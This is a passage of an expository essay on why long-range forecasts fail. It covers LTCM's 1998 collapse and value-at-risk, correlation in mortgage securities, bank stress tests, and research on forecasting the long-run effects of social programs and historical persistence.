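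World3 is also hard to test because the relationships that cause the collapse have little effect until it is close. While obtaining resources takes about 5% of capital, growth data can't show whether that share would later jump to 50%. Forrest warns in *Time-Related Sources of Model Failure* that slow feedback loops that a modeler can safely ignore over a short period may dominate a longer one, and that new loops can appear when people find new products or new uses for waste. A model that has matched history can therefore fail because it contains a feedback that is too strong, or because it lacks one that has not yet started to matter.

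Researchers could learn more by measuring quantities that should change before the turning point. A steep rise in the share of the world's capital used to obtain resources would support the standard run, even while industry was still growing. If that share stayed low for decades while industry kept growing, that would be evidence against a collapse caused by scarce resources, but would not rule out one caused by pollution.

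## Financial risk models before the 1998 and 2008 crises

A bank can check its forecast of tomorrow's losses by tomorrow evening, while no one can find out within a few years whether the collapse that World3 projected will happen. In the 1990s banks and investment funds also had far more data than any city planner, and a lot of money depended on accurate forecasts. Their risk models seemed to work for years at a time, then failed badly in 1998 and again in 2007 and 2008.

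### Value-at-risk

Value-at-risk is the loss that an investor expects to exceed only rarely over a given period. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk is $10 million at 99% confidence, the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in 100, or two or three days a year. The figure does not measure how much the bank will lose on those days. In *Long-Term Value at Risk*, Dowd counts the measure among the most significant recent developments in risk management.

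To calculate it, an analyst needs the volatility of each position (the standard deviation of its gains and losses), the correlations between positions, and the shape of the distribution. The first two usually come from recent prices. The simplest choice for the third is the normal distribution, or bell curve, in which 1% of results are more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average. If the average daily gain is close to zero,

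value-at-risk at 99% = 2.33 × standard deviation of the whole portfolio

For n positions of equal risk, each with standard deviation s and with the same correlation ρ between every pair,

standard deviation of the portfolio = s × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

For example, suppose a fund has 20 positions and each has a standard deviation of $10 million.

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the portfolio | 99% value-at-risk |
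|---|---|---|
| 0 | $45 million | $104 million |
| 0.1 | $76 million | $177 million |
| 0.3 | $116 million | $269 million |
| 0.7 | $169 million | $393 million |

Spreading money over many positions reduces risk a great deal if they are unrelated, but much less if they tend to lose money together. An analyst who gets the correlation wrong can therefore badly misjudge the total risk, even if she is right about the risk of each position.

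Recent prices can also mislead an investor who uses them to choose what to buy, because some assets have had stable prices through luck rather than safety. *Any Regulation of Risk Increases Risk* (2010) calculates that when standard deviations are estimated from 60 periods of data, the lowest 1% of estimates average only 76% of the true figure. A rule that lets banks hold less capital against assets with low measured risk gives them a reason to pick those assets.

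### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) began trading in 1994 as a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for institutions and wealthy people. Its partners included Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton, who shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics. According to *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, the fund earned about 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996 and slightly less than 20% in 1997. The group consisted of the heads of the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and two market regulators.

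Much of LTCM's profit came from convergence trades. The fund bought one asset, borrowed and sold a very similar but more expensive one, and waited for the gap between their prices to narrow. It had to buy back the borrowed asset later.

*Arbitrage*, by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, describes a trade that the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) made in the shares of Royal Dutch and Shell. The two companies split the income of a single oil business 60:40, so their shares should have traded at a fixed ratio. In 1997 Royal Dutch shares were about 8% more expensive than that ratio implied, partly for tax reasons, and LTCM expected a change in British tax law to remove much of the gap.

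If the fund buys $100 million of Shell and sells an equivalent claim in Royal Dutch for $108 million, it makes $8 million when the gap closes, whether oil companies have done well or badly. If the gap instead widens to 17% while the Shell shares are still worth $100 million, buying back the Royal Dutch shares would cost $117 million, so the fund has lost $9 million for the time being. The gap rose above 17% at times in 1998, and it disappeared in 2001.

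Price gaps in most convergence trades were much smaller, so LTCM borrowed heavily to make the trades worthwhile. In a typical trade on the gap between two interest rates, it held a $5 billion position with only $100 million to $125 million of its own capital. It made $35 million, which was 0.7% of the position but 28 to 35% of the capital. A loss of 2 to 2.5% of the position would have used up all of that capital.

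At the end of 1997, LTCM returned $2.7 billion to its investors. This left it with $4.8 billion in capital, but it apparently kept its positions as large as before. In August 1998 it had more than $125 billion in assets, over 25 times its capital at the start of the year.

Over five years of data, the correlations between LTCM's trades were typically 0.1 or less, but its partners used about 0.3 in their analyses in case the trades became more correlated. Their model predicted that the fund's value would vary by 14.5% a year. It varied by 11%, so until 1998 the model would have seemed too cautious.

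The fund told investors that its standard deviation was about $45 million a day and $206 million a month. (The monthly figure is the daily figure times √21, as in a random walk over 21 trading days.) This implied 99% confidence that it would not lose more than $480 million in a month.

On August 17, 1998, Russia devalued the ruble and stopped paying some of its debts. LTCM had little money in Russia, but frightened investors around the world sold risky or illiquid assets and bought the safest ones. LTCM had mostly bet that prices would move the opposite way. On August 21 it lost $550 million, about 12 times its daily standard deviation.

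| Date in 1998 | LTCM's capital | Loss since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| January 1 | $4.8 billion | |
| July 31 | $4.1 billion | $0.7 billion |
| August 31 | $2.3 billion | $1.8 billion |
| September 23, before the rescue | About $0.4 billion | About $1.9 billion |

The August loss was nearly nine times the monthly standard deviation. If monthly results had followed a normal distribution with that standard deviation, we would not expect such a loss even once in the age of the universe. The losses also raised the fund's leverage, the ratio of its assets to its capital. By the end of August, the fund held $125 billion in assets against $2.3 billion of capital, a ratio of 54 to 1, although it had not expanded its positions.

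LTCM estimated that its default could cost its 17 largest trading partners between $3 billion and $5 billion. On September 23, at a meeting hosted by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 14 financial firms agreed to put $3.6 billion into the fund in return for a 90% stake.

Jorion (2000) concluded in *Risk management lessons from Long-Term Capital Management* that the fund had severely underestimated its risk because it relied on a short history and concentrated its bets. The Working Group similarly noted that LTCM had spread its money over many countries and markets but was betting in nearly all of them that gaps between prices would narrow. During the crisis, the correlations between its trades jumped to about 0.7.

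The change in correlations explains only part of the loss. By the formula above, a rise from 0.1 to 0.7 multiplies a portfolio's standard deviation by at most √7, or about 2.6, however many trades it holds. Even with that correction, the August loss would have been more than three standard deviations. Individual trades must also have moved much further than expected. LTCM estimated that the gap between the interest rates on dollar swaps (contracts to exchange fixed for floating interest) and on government bonds would average 0.30 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.15 a year. According to a McGraw Hill case study, the gap for ten-year swaps reached almost 1 point in September 1998. If the two figures refer to similar swaps, the gap was more than four standard deviations above the average.

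### Leverage or imitation?

The Working Group's main concern was excessive leverage. MacKenzie, who interviewed LTCM's partners and some of their competitors, accepts that leverage made the fund vulnerable, but he thinks imitation, rather than leverage, explains why so many unrelated prices moved against it at once. Traders at other firms had noticed LTCM's profits and looked for similar trades, so by 1998 many of them held overlapping positions.

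In July 1998, Salomon Brothers, the bank where LTCM's founders had worked, closed its American desk for such trades and quickly sold the desk's holdings. The sales lowered the value of similar positions at other firms. After the Russian default, more firms sold to limit their losses, and each sale caused losses for those that had not yet sold.

A simple formula shows how this kind of reflexivity can turn a small shock into a large one. Suppose that some outside event lowers a price by 1%, and that each 1% fall forces holders to sell enough to lower it by another k%. The total fall is

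1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k) percent

The price falls by 2% if k is 0.5 and by 10% if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the price keeps falling until new buyers appear or the holders have nothing left to sell. The value of k depends on how many firms hold the same trade and how much they have borrowed. An analyst can't estimate it from a period in which nobody had to sell, just as a modeler can't measure World3's resource limits while resources are cheap.

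Value-at-risk itself may have increased k. If volatility doubles, traders who are already at their value-at-risk limits have to halve their positions, and many will have to do so in the same week. The news article *VAR “not to blame” for 1998 crisis, says leading academic* (2002) reports Jorion's reply that there is no evidence for this. His study covered the capital rules for commercial banks, so it does not rule out the same effect at hedge funds or on individual trading desks.

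Some price movements in 1998 are hard to explain without imitation or fear of forced sales. Royal Dutch and Shell shares were claims on the same income, so a general fear of default does not easily explain why the gap between their prices doubled. LTCM also held a few "hurricane bonds", which lose value when hurricanes cause heavy insurance losses. These bonds fell 20% on September 2, when LTCM reported its August results to investors, although hurricanes had not become more likely.

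Banks that had bought options from LTCM also had a reason to value them as unfavorably to the fund as they plausibly could, because the fund then had to give the banks more collateral before it failed. LTCM lost about $1 billion on these options in September. MacKenzie compares this stage of the crisis to a bank run.

His account calls for caution because much of it comes from people who had worked at LTCM, and they would probably rather blame imitators than their own borrowing. MacKenzie also points out that LTCM's leverage of about 27 to 1 in early 1998 equalled the average for the five largest American investment banks. But the Working Group noted that banks' trading desks can often draw on other sources of cash and income, which LTCM lacked. Most hedge funds that reported their leverage had less than 2 to 1.

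The two explanations are compatible, because forced selling requires both shared positions and debt. A fund without debt could have held its Royal Dutch and Shell trade until 2001 and profited. But if LTCM alone had borrowed less, its imitators might still have had to sell, and prices could have fallen almost as far. Regulators were poorly equipped to foresee this. *Long-Term Capital Management*, a 1999 report by the US General Accounting Office, found that they had concentrated on individual firms and markets and neglected the connections between them.

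### Making safe securities out of risky loans

Correlation mattered even more in the American mortgage market. To sell to cautious investors, a bank can pool many mortgages and sell ranked claims on the pool, known as tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the highest loses nothing until the tranches below it are gone.

Suppose a pool contains 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and the top tranche loses money only if more than 15 default. If the loans default independently, the chance of such a loss is about 1 in 27,000.

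Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a bad year, in which 23% of loans typically default, while in other years 3% do. The average is still 5%, since 0.1 × 23 + 0.9 × 3 = 5. But in a bad year the top tranche is almost certain to lose money, so its overall chance of a loss is nearly 10%. An investor who knows only the average default rate can't tell these two pools apart. In nine years out of ten, the second pool will probably look slightly safer than the first.

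In *On Default Correlation*, the statistician Li (2000) offered a way to calculate how likely borrowers are to default together. He estimated the time until each borrower defaults from market prices, such as those of risky bonds, then combined the estimates using a copula, a function that joins several probability distributions into one. The best-known version is the Gaussian copula, which uses the normal distribution.

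In its simplest form, each loan gets a score:

score = √ρ × state of the economy + √(1 − ρ) × borrower's own luck

Both parts of a loan's score are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The loan defaults if its score is below −1.645, which happens 5% of the time whatever ρ is. A higher ρ makes loans more likely to default together, because their scores depend more on the economy they share.

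| Correlation ρ | Average number of defaults | Chance of more than 15 defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.004% |
| 0.1 | 5 | About 2.5% |
| 0.3 | 5 | About 8% |

Li's formula does not provide the value of the correlation ρ, so analysts had to estimate it from historical data or market prices. Data from years of rising house prices contained little information about what would happen if prices fell everywhere. Market prices also had a weakness, because the traders who set them often used similar models. A more sophisticated formula would also have given the wrong answer if it used a correlation from good years, although critics later blamed Li's formula for the crisis.

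A long history would not have settled the question either. Suppose 50 years of records show no nationwide bad year. Such a record would occur about 61% of the time if the true annual chance of a bad year were 1%, and about 8% of the time if it were 5%. The records are evidence against the higher figure, but they are much too weak to support a rating that depends on the chance being close to zero.

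Coval, Jurek and Stafford showed in *The Economics of Structured Finance* (2009) that dividing a pool of loans into tranches magnifies errors in estimating the loans' risk. In their example with independent loans, if the true chance of default is 6% instead of 5%, expected losses on the whole pool rise by only a fifth, but the top tranche becomes about eight times as likely to lose money. They concluded that most of these securities could have received high ratings only if the rating agencies were extraordinarily confident in their estimates of default risks and correlations.

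Moody's, one of the three main rating agencies, later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. But the economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig found that top-rated American mortgage securities without government backing had lost only 2.3% on average by the end of 2013. Losses were much worse on many of the securities that banks had built from the lower tranches of other pools. Those tranches could all lose money in the same bad year, so combining them gave little protection.

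### What analysts expected from falling house prices

A homeowner who loses her job can usually repay her mortgage by selling the house, unless it is worth less than she owes. A fall in house prices therefore causes defaults. American house prices began to weaken in the spring of 2006 and fell by more than a quarter over the next six years.

Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009), in *Making sense of the subprime crisis*, asked whether people in the mortgage market could have foreseen the wave of foreclosures. (Subprime loans go to people with poor credit records.) The main cause was the fall in house prices. Lenders had also relaxed their standards, but not enough to explain the foreclosures. Mortgages issued in 2006 defaulted more often on average than even the riskiest category from 2004, and the mix of loans had changed far too little to account for that.

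Gerardi and colleagues found that the data available before the 2008 crisis were good enough to show that a large fall in house prices would cause many more foreclosures, although some standard models would have underestimated the increase. They also read what analysts wrote at the time. Most understood that a fall in prices would be disastrous for the market, but thought one was unlikely.

In August 2005, analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers set out several scenarios for a pool of subprime loans. In the central one, house prices kept rising and the pool lost about 6% of its value. In the worst, which they called a "meltdown" and gave a 5% probability, prices fell by 5% a year for three years and the pool lost about 17%.

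If we count a fall in house prices as the action, the effect forecast held up fairly well, but the state forecast failed. The effect was easier to predict than most because much of it is arithmetic about who owes more than their house is worth, and because analysts had already seen what happens in regional falls. They had much less evidence for estimating the chance of a national fall.

One event can't prove that a 5% probability was wrong. A stronger criticism is that the analysts' worst scenario, three years of 5% falls, amounts to only a 14% decline, roughly half the actual one.

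Some of the failure may have come from incentives rather than forecasting. Calomiris (2008) puts much of the blame on conflicts of interest between asset managers and the clients whose money they invested. A manager who earns fees on every security she buys has a reason to accept optimistic assumptions, even if she doubts them. To the extent that Calomiris is right, improving the forecasts would have helped less than changing how managers were paid.

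### "25 standard deviations"

In August 2007, a year before the worst of the crisis, several hedge funds that traded shares by computer lost a lot of money within days. One of them belonged to Goldman Sachs. The bank's chief financial officer, David Viniar, told the Financial Times that it had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

*How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculated how rare a loss of 25 standard deviations would be if daily results followed a normal distribution.

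| Size of the loss | Expected about once in |
|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 44 trading days |
| 3 standard deviations | 3 years |
| 5 standard deviations | 14,000 years |
| 7 standard deviations | 3 billion years |
| 25 standard deviations | 10¹³⁵ years |

The more sensible conclusion is that the model was wrong. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) makes this argument about LTCM, two of whose partners reportedly called its losses a "10 sigma" event, meaning ten standard deviations from the mean. Suppose someone was almost certain the normal distribution was right, and gave only a one-in-a-million chance to an alternative in which such a loss happens on one day in 10,000. Under the normal distribution, the chance of such a loss is about 1 in 10²³. After seeing the loss, that person should think the alternative is more than a trillion times as likely as the normal distribution.

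The probability of a 25-standard-deviation loss depends heavily on the choice of distribution. Dowd and colleagues underestimate this when they dismiss a reply that defenders could make, that everyone in finance knows large losses are more common than the normal distribution implies. They say the event would still be practically impossible even if its true probability were 10¹⁰⁰ times higher. But under Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a fat-tailed alternative that analysts sometimes use for daily returns, such a loss would come about once in 300 years of trading. A single one would then be bad luck, but several in a row would still suggest that the volatility estimate was wrong.

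A calm period can lead a model to underestimate the standard deviation. If the true standard deviation is ten times the estimate, a "25-standard-deviation" loss is really a 2.5-standard-deviation loss, which should happen once or twice in a typical year. The journalist Felix Salmon, in *One Question for David Viniar*, pointed out at the time that markets had been volatile that month, but not outrageously so.

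*WARNING* (2010), an article on the limits of mathematical models in finance, examines a simple trading strategy similar to those the funds used. With a typical amount of borrowing, the strategy lost about 25% over three days in August 2007, or seven standard deviations based on its volatility in 2006. The article argues that a longer history of share prices would have helped very little, because markets change over time. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, who had simulated the strategy's performance that month, suspected that one or more large funds had sold their holdings quickly, causing losses for others with the same trades. If so, the events of August 2007 resembled those of 1998 on a smaller scale.

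Goldman had a similar surprise in 2015. From 2011, the Swiss central bank had stopped the franc from rising above a fixed rate against the euro, so the exchange rate hardly moved when it was near that limit. When the bank dropped the limit in January 2015, the franc jumped. According to the economist John Kay, Viniar's successor called this a "20-plus standard deviation" event. Past volatility was low because of the policy, so it was no guide to how the franc would move once the policy ended. Lucas had made the same point about inflation and unemployment.

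### From days to decades

Market prices are unusually hard to predict because traders act on any pattern they find, which tends to remove it. By contrast, forecasting the number of 60-year-olds in 2066 does not change that number. Experts' inability to forecast a month of market prices therefore does not show that nobody can forecast forty years of a whole society.

Short-term risk models also leave out things that matter over longer periods. Suppose a fund gains 0.03% on an average day, with a standard deviation of 1%. The average gain hardly matters over one day, but over ten years, or about 2,500 trading days, the gains add up to 75% before compounding, while the standard deviation grows only to 50%, because √2,500 is 50. If the true average is 0.01% a day, the ten-year forecast is too high by 50 percentage points, although the error would be too small to notice in a day's results. Dowd's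 paper on long-term value-at-risk warns against extending daily estimates this way. In a separate paper, Jorion cites research that found little evidence that anyone can predict volatility more than ten days ahead.

LTCM's long-range forecast about Royal Dutch and Shell proved correct. The fund failed because it could not survive the losses that came first. Similarly, a city that borrows heavily to prepare for growth in 2060 could be right about 2060 but run out of money in 2035. A planner using a long-range forecast may therefore also need to know how bad the intervening years could be.

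Analysts who had thousands of days of prices still underestimated losses because those days did not include a comparable crisis. Anyone forecasting the next forty years has the same problem, but has far fewer separate periods to learn from and must wait much longer to discover a mistake. This is a good reason to distrust narrow ranges in long-term forecasts, particularly where many people could react to trouble in the same way.

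### Stress tests

A bank can use what it knows about the effect of a crash without knowing how likely the crash is. In a stress test, it assumes, for example, a 30% fall in house prices and calculates whether it would survive. This resembles the robust planning London uses for its flood defences.

LTCM had run stress tests too. Its partners considered a stock market crash, an Italian default and the failure of European monetary union, and they set money aside in case lenders demanded more collateral. But the Working Group concluded that neither LTCM nor its lenders had fully considered what would happen if many markets became illiquid at once. After the 2008 crisis, Jorion (2009) recommended in *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis* that firms rely more on stress tests. He thought risk models had failed in the crisis largely because of changes in regulation and market structure,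 which past prices would not have revealed.

Governments then began running official stress tests. In 2009, American regulators tested the 19 largest bank holding companies against a scenario with a deeper recession than most forecasters expected, and told ten of them to raise $75 billion in capital between them. That scenario assumed unemployment would average 8.9% in 2009, but it actually averaged 9.3%.

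Later stress tests also missed the problems that mattered. In July 2010, Ireland's two largest banks passed a European test, but by the end of November Ireland had agreed to an international rescue, largely because of its banks. In 2022, the main scenario in the American test assumed that interest rates would stay low. They rose sharply instead, and Silicon Valley Bank failed the following March after heavy losses on its bonds. The bank was not yet subject to the test, but passing it would have been little evidence that the bank could survive higher rates.

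A stress test can still help with an event its scenarios left out, because the capital banks hold to pass it absorbs losses whatever their cause. In early 2020, the most severe scenario in the American test had unemployment peaking at 10%. The pandemic pushed actual unemployment above 14% that April, and none of the largest banks failed. But governments and central banks gave households, firms and markets enormous support, so it is hard to tell whether the banks' capital alone would have been enough.

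## Whether the long-run effects of an action can be forecast

Every forecast of an action's effects is hard to check because nobody can observe what would have happened without the action. For example, nobody can rerun 2020 without the government support to see how many banks would have survived on their own capital. Researchers have only recently begun to test forecasts of long-run effects, mostly on social programs small enough to study by experiment.

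### Shared shocks and changing circumstances

The effect of an action can still be easier to forecast than the state of a society. Suppose a town offers job training, and an economist forecasts how much it will raise participants' incomes in ten years. If a recession lowers everyone's income by $3,000, the difference between people who took the training and people who didn't stays the same. Her forecast of the training's effect can therefore be accurate even if her forecast of incomes is far off.

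Suppose her forecasts of income with and without the training each have a typical error of e, and the two errors have a correlation of ρ. Then

typical error in the effect = e × √(2(1 − ρ))

If e is $3,000 and ρ is 0.99, the typical error in the effect is about $420. If ρ is 0.5, the error is $3,000. But effects are usually much smaller than incomes. If the course raises incomes by $500, even an error of $420 may leave it unclear whether the course is worth its cost.

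Shocks do not cancel if they change the effect itself. A recession would change the effect of job training, for example, if it left no vacancies for newly trained workers. *Forecasting Causal Effects of Future Interventions* (Forastiere, Li and Baccini, 2024) examines when an effect measured in the past will carry over to a future period. For example, the restrictions on social contact imposed in the spring of 2020 might prevent fewer deaths at a later stage of an epidemic, when people may behave differently anyway. An official can survey her own city before copying a policy from another, but she can't survey the people of 2066. Forastiere and colleagues note that governments often assume, without saying so, that everything will stay the same.

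Forecasting an action's effect can therefore require forecasting the state of the society it acts on. If tutoring raises weak pupils' test scores by 10 points and strong pupils' by 2, and half of all pupils are weak, the average gain is 6 points. If only a quarter of pupils are weak in thirty years, the average gain will be 4 points, even though tutoring will help each kind of pupil as much as before.

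When there is no untreated group, analysts sometimes extend the trend from before the action to estimate what would have happened without it. Botosaru, Giacomini and Weidner show that even simple trends can give an unbiased estimate of the average effect. But the estimate approaches the true value as the number of cases grows only if no unforeseeable shock hits all the cases between the action and the measurement. This assumption is reasonable for some effects measured after a year, but very poor over forty years of a city's history.

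### Asking people to predict trial results

In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign people to a program, so the untreated group shows roughly what would have happened without it. In *Forecasting Long-Run Causal Effects*, Bernard and Schoenegger (2024) used seven trials that had measured effects over at least five years. They collected 25,980 forecasts from 511 people, including experienced forecasters, academics and members of the public.

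David Bernard described the design in *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a funding proposal for an earlier version of the study. Participants could see only a trial's early results, typically from its second year, and had to predict the results after five to ten years. A prediction for year ten was in effect an eight-year forecast, but Bernard could score it much sooner because the trial had begun years before.

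Experienced forecasters and academics both did better than the public, and the forecasters also did better than the academics on the main measure, which scored the whole range of effects a person thought likely. But neither group consistently beat simple benchmarks. Bernard and Schoenegger also gave randomly chosen participants advice on forecasting, details of the program or facts about the place, and found no evidence that any of it improved accuracy.

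In the earlier version, forecasters and academics did about equally well when Bernard scored only their central estimates. The forecasters' advantage came from judging their own uncertainty better, though every group was overconfident. The comparison included few experienced forecasters. Bernard wanted 30 but spent $1,100 on them, enough for about 11 at the planned rate of about $100 each.

People do somewhat better on a broader set of questions. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analyzed the first 100 projects on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers ask others to predict their results. The projects drew 53,298 forecasts, and results were available for 66 of them. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but their average forecasts predicted well which studies would have larger effects. Expertise in the field did not improve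 accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

Forecasts that are too high can still help a government choose between programs. Suppose forecasters expect three programs to raise test scores by 2, 4 and 7 points, and the true gains are 0.5, 2 and 4. If the programs cost the same, the government could use the forecasts to pick the best one. But the forecasts would mislead a government deciding whether the best one was worth paying for. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking such forecasts and giving more weight to people with good records. A government could use past studies to estimate how much to shrink them, but there are very few such studies for forty-year effects.

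AI systems have recently done well on a similar task. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six language models the plans of economic studies, almost all of them randomized trials, and asked them to predict the effects. The results became public only after the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 862 questions from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, or 0.8 points on a test with a standard deviation of 15 points.

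| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predict no effect | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

The errors are small partly because the effects are small. Taking square roots gives a typical effect of 0.20 standard deviations and a typical error of 0.15, and part of that error came from chance variation in the trials. The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models, the ranges that should have contained 80% of results contained between 75 and 83%.

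Vivalt chose studies with detailed plans, and these studies may be easier to forecast than most. Her main figures also combine effects measured after different lengths of time, so they don't show how fast accuracy falls over decades. Researchers could give AI systems the questions from Bernard and Schoenegger's seven trials, but the answers may already be in the systems' training data.

### Predicting late effects from early ones

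Early results can mislead in either direction. In 2008, Uganda gave groups of young people grants of about $400 a person to start skilled trades. After four years, their earnings were 38% higher than those of similar people without grants, but after nine years the difference had largely disappeared. In the 1990s, an American experiment gave poor families vouchers to move to richer neighborhoods. For years, researchers found no effect on adults' earnings. Yet by their mid-twenties, children who had moved before age 13 earned about 31% more than those whose families had not received vouchers.

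In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) propose a way to estimate such late effects without waiting for them. Using older data on other people whose early and late outcomes are both known, they fit a model that predicts the late outcome from several early ones. They then use this model to predict the late outcome for everyone in a new trial. The estimated long-run effect is the difference between the average predictions for the treated and untreated groups.

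Suppose the method uses only one early outcome, earnings in year two, and people who earn $1,000 more than others that year typically earn $600 more in year ten. If training raises earnings by $500 in year two, the method predicts a gain of $300 in year ten.

This method works only if the program affects the late outcome entirely through the early outcomes that the researchers measured. The American vouchers would fail this condition if the researchers had measured only parents' earnings. The relation between early and late outcomes must also be the same in the new trial as in the older data, and Lucas's critique gives a reason to doubt that the relation stays the same when policy changes.

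Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tested the method on nine long-run trials in poor countries and found that it underestimated the benefits, whichever statistical model they used. In a later analysis of eight trials, the average underestimate was 0.047 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.027, so this bias could be due to chance. Individual errors varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.133.

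The method is likely to underestimate a program's long-run effect when the early measurements miss some of the ways the program helps. It can also overestimate the effect. If pupils in the older data who scored well early often received more tutoring later, the model will count the benefits of that extra tutoring as effects of their early scores. A new program that offers tutoring for only one year will then look more effective than it is.

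The effects of policies that continue for decades are even harder to forecast. *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (Tran et al., 2024) points out that early measurements can't capture the whole effect of a medicine that people take every day, or a pollutant that they keep breathing, because it goes on affecting them afterward. The same is true of a rent cap or a flood barrier.

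The evidence from trials may also be too favorable. *Using RCTs to Estimate Long-Run Impacts in Development Economics*, by Bouguen, Huang and colleagues, reports that several trials have found large long-run benefits, but that researchers have followed relatively few trials long enough to measure such effects. Researchers may be more willing to pay for a follow-up when the early results look promising.

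### How much weight a distant estimate deserves

A planner who receives an uncertain estimate should usually believe only part of it. In a report for Rethink Priorities, Bernard used a model by Duncan Webb to work out how large that part should be. Before seeing the estimate, the planner thinks the effect is as likely to be harmful as helpful, and her uncertainty about it has variance V. The estimate equals the true effect plus noise with variance N. If both follow a normal distribution, her best guess after seeing the estimate is

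weight × estimate, where weight = V ÷ (V + N)

With V = 1, an estimated benefit of 100 shrinks as follows.

| Noise variance | Weight | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 20 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 10 |

An estimate with a noise variance of 9 must be five times as large as one with a noise variance of 1 to count equally.

To measure how quickly noise grows, Bernard used the surrogate index to forecast the results of the eight trials one to 20 years ahead. He compared forecasts of the same outcome at different horizons, so any tendency for distant questions to be easier could not distort the comparison. The noise variance grew by only 0.0009 a year. He set V at 0.054, the variance of the trials' actual long-run effects. With these rounded figures, the weight after t years is 60 ÷ (60 + t), or 75% at 20 years and 60% at 40. By Bernard's own calculation, it falls to 10% after 561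 years.

These numbers are very uncertain. The 95% range for the yearly growth in noise runs from below zero to 0.0031. At the top of that range, the weight at 40 years is about 30%. The 40-year figures also assume that noise keeps growing linearly beyond the longest trial. The programs, such as cash grants and deworming, were much simpler than redesigning a city.

V may also change with time. It grows if the planner thinks an action could have larger effects later, for better or worse. If V rises from 1 to 4 to 9 along with the noise, the weight stays at 0.5 however distant the estimate. A reader of Bernard's report argued instead that effects usually fade and V shrinks. In that case, the planner should discount distant estimates more heavily than Bernard did.

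Distant years can matter a lot in total even if each one gets little weight. Suppose someone estimates that an action will bring a benefit of 1 every year for 6,000 years. With Bernard's central figures, the first 60 years count for about 42 after shrinking, and the remaining 5,940 count for about 235. But if noise grows with the 1.5th power of time, another case he considered, all future years together count for only about 37. Whether the planner should care mainly about this century or later ones depends on which curve is right, and twenty years of trial data can't show that.

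### Effects that last for centuries

Some economists have looked for effects that lasted much longer than any trial. Under a system called the mita, Spain's colonial government forced many villages in Peru and Bolivia to send a seventh of their adult men to work in its mines from 1573 to 1812. Melissa Dell compared Peruvian districts on either side of the mita's boundary and estimated in a 2010 paper that the system still lowered household consumption in the affected districts by about 25%.

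Many similar studies compare places across a country or the world and report that something in the distant past predicts incomes or attitudes today. Morgan Kelly objected in 2019 that neighboring places resemble each other for many reasons, so they are not independent observations. If 100 districts belong to ten regions, and all the districts in a region are identical, a researcher has only ten independent observations. Treating the districts as 100 independent observations makes the standard error about a third of its proper size, so a result that appears to be five standard errors from zero is only about 1.6 standard errors away.

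Kelly examined 27 such studies from leading journals. He replaced the historical variable with artificial data that were random except that nearby places had similar values. In most of the studies, the artificial data often explained modern outcomes better than the real history did. This is a serious reason to doubt that the results are as certain as reported, though it does not show that the past had no effect. The problem is less likely to affect Dell's comparison of neighboring districts than a comparison of distant countries, because the two sides of a boundary usually have more in common.

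Even a real effect may be smaller than it looks. Economists often study institutions by finding a past event that changed them and had no other influence on income. Casey and Klemp show that this method generally gives the wrong long-run effect when the event is old but the measure of institutions is modern. Suppose better institutions in 1800 raise incomes today by 10%, and half of the original difference in institutions has since disappeared. The method divides the 10% by the half that remains and gives an effect of 20%. When Casey and Klemp corrected for the time gap, they found smaller effects than earlier studies had.

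Some very large shocks have little lasting effect. American bombing destroyed large parts of many Japanese cities in the Second World War, but Donald Davis and David Weinstein found in 2002 that most had returned to their earlier size relative to other Japanese cities within about 20 years. The effects of the mita persisted, so neither case alone is a reliable guide to whether the effects of another shock will last.

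Lasting effects are also much easier to find afterwards than to foresee. A Spanish official in 1573 could have predicted that forced labor would harm the miners. To predict lower consumption in the same districts four centuries later, he would have had to know how land ownership and roads would develop after Spanish rule in South America ended, more than two centuries after his time.

### Do unforeseeable effects cancel?

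If small actions can have effects for centuries, most of what follows from any choice may be impossible to foresee. In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. Lenman argued that ordinary actions also change who is born, and that the foreseeable consequences of an action are a tiny part of the total. He took this as an objection to consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong only because of its consequences.

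The common reply that unforeseeable effects cancel out is true only of their expected total. Suppose an act has a foreseeable benefit of 1 and 1,000 independent unforeseeable effects, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The expected total of the unforeseeable effects is zero, so the act is still worth doing. But their actual total is typically about 32 in either direction, and the act has only about a 51% chance of turning out better than doing nothing.

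Lenman thought such a slight advantage gave people too weak a reason to act. Hilary Greaves answered in "Cluelessness" (2016) that the expected value is reason enough in such cases. Helping someone across a road may delay a driver and change which child he later conceives. But for every way helping could lead to disaster, there is an equally likely way not helping could. Greaves called this simple cluelessness and did not think it should trouble anyone.

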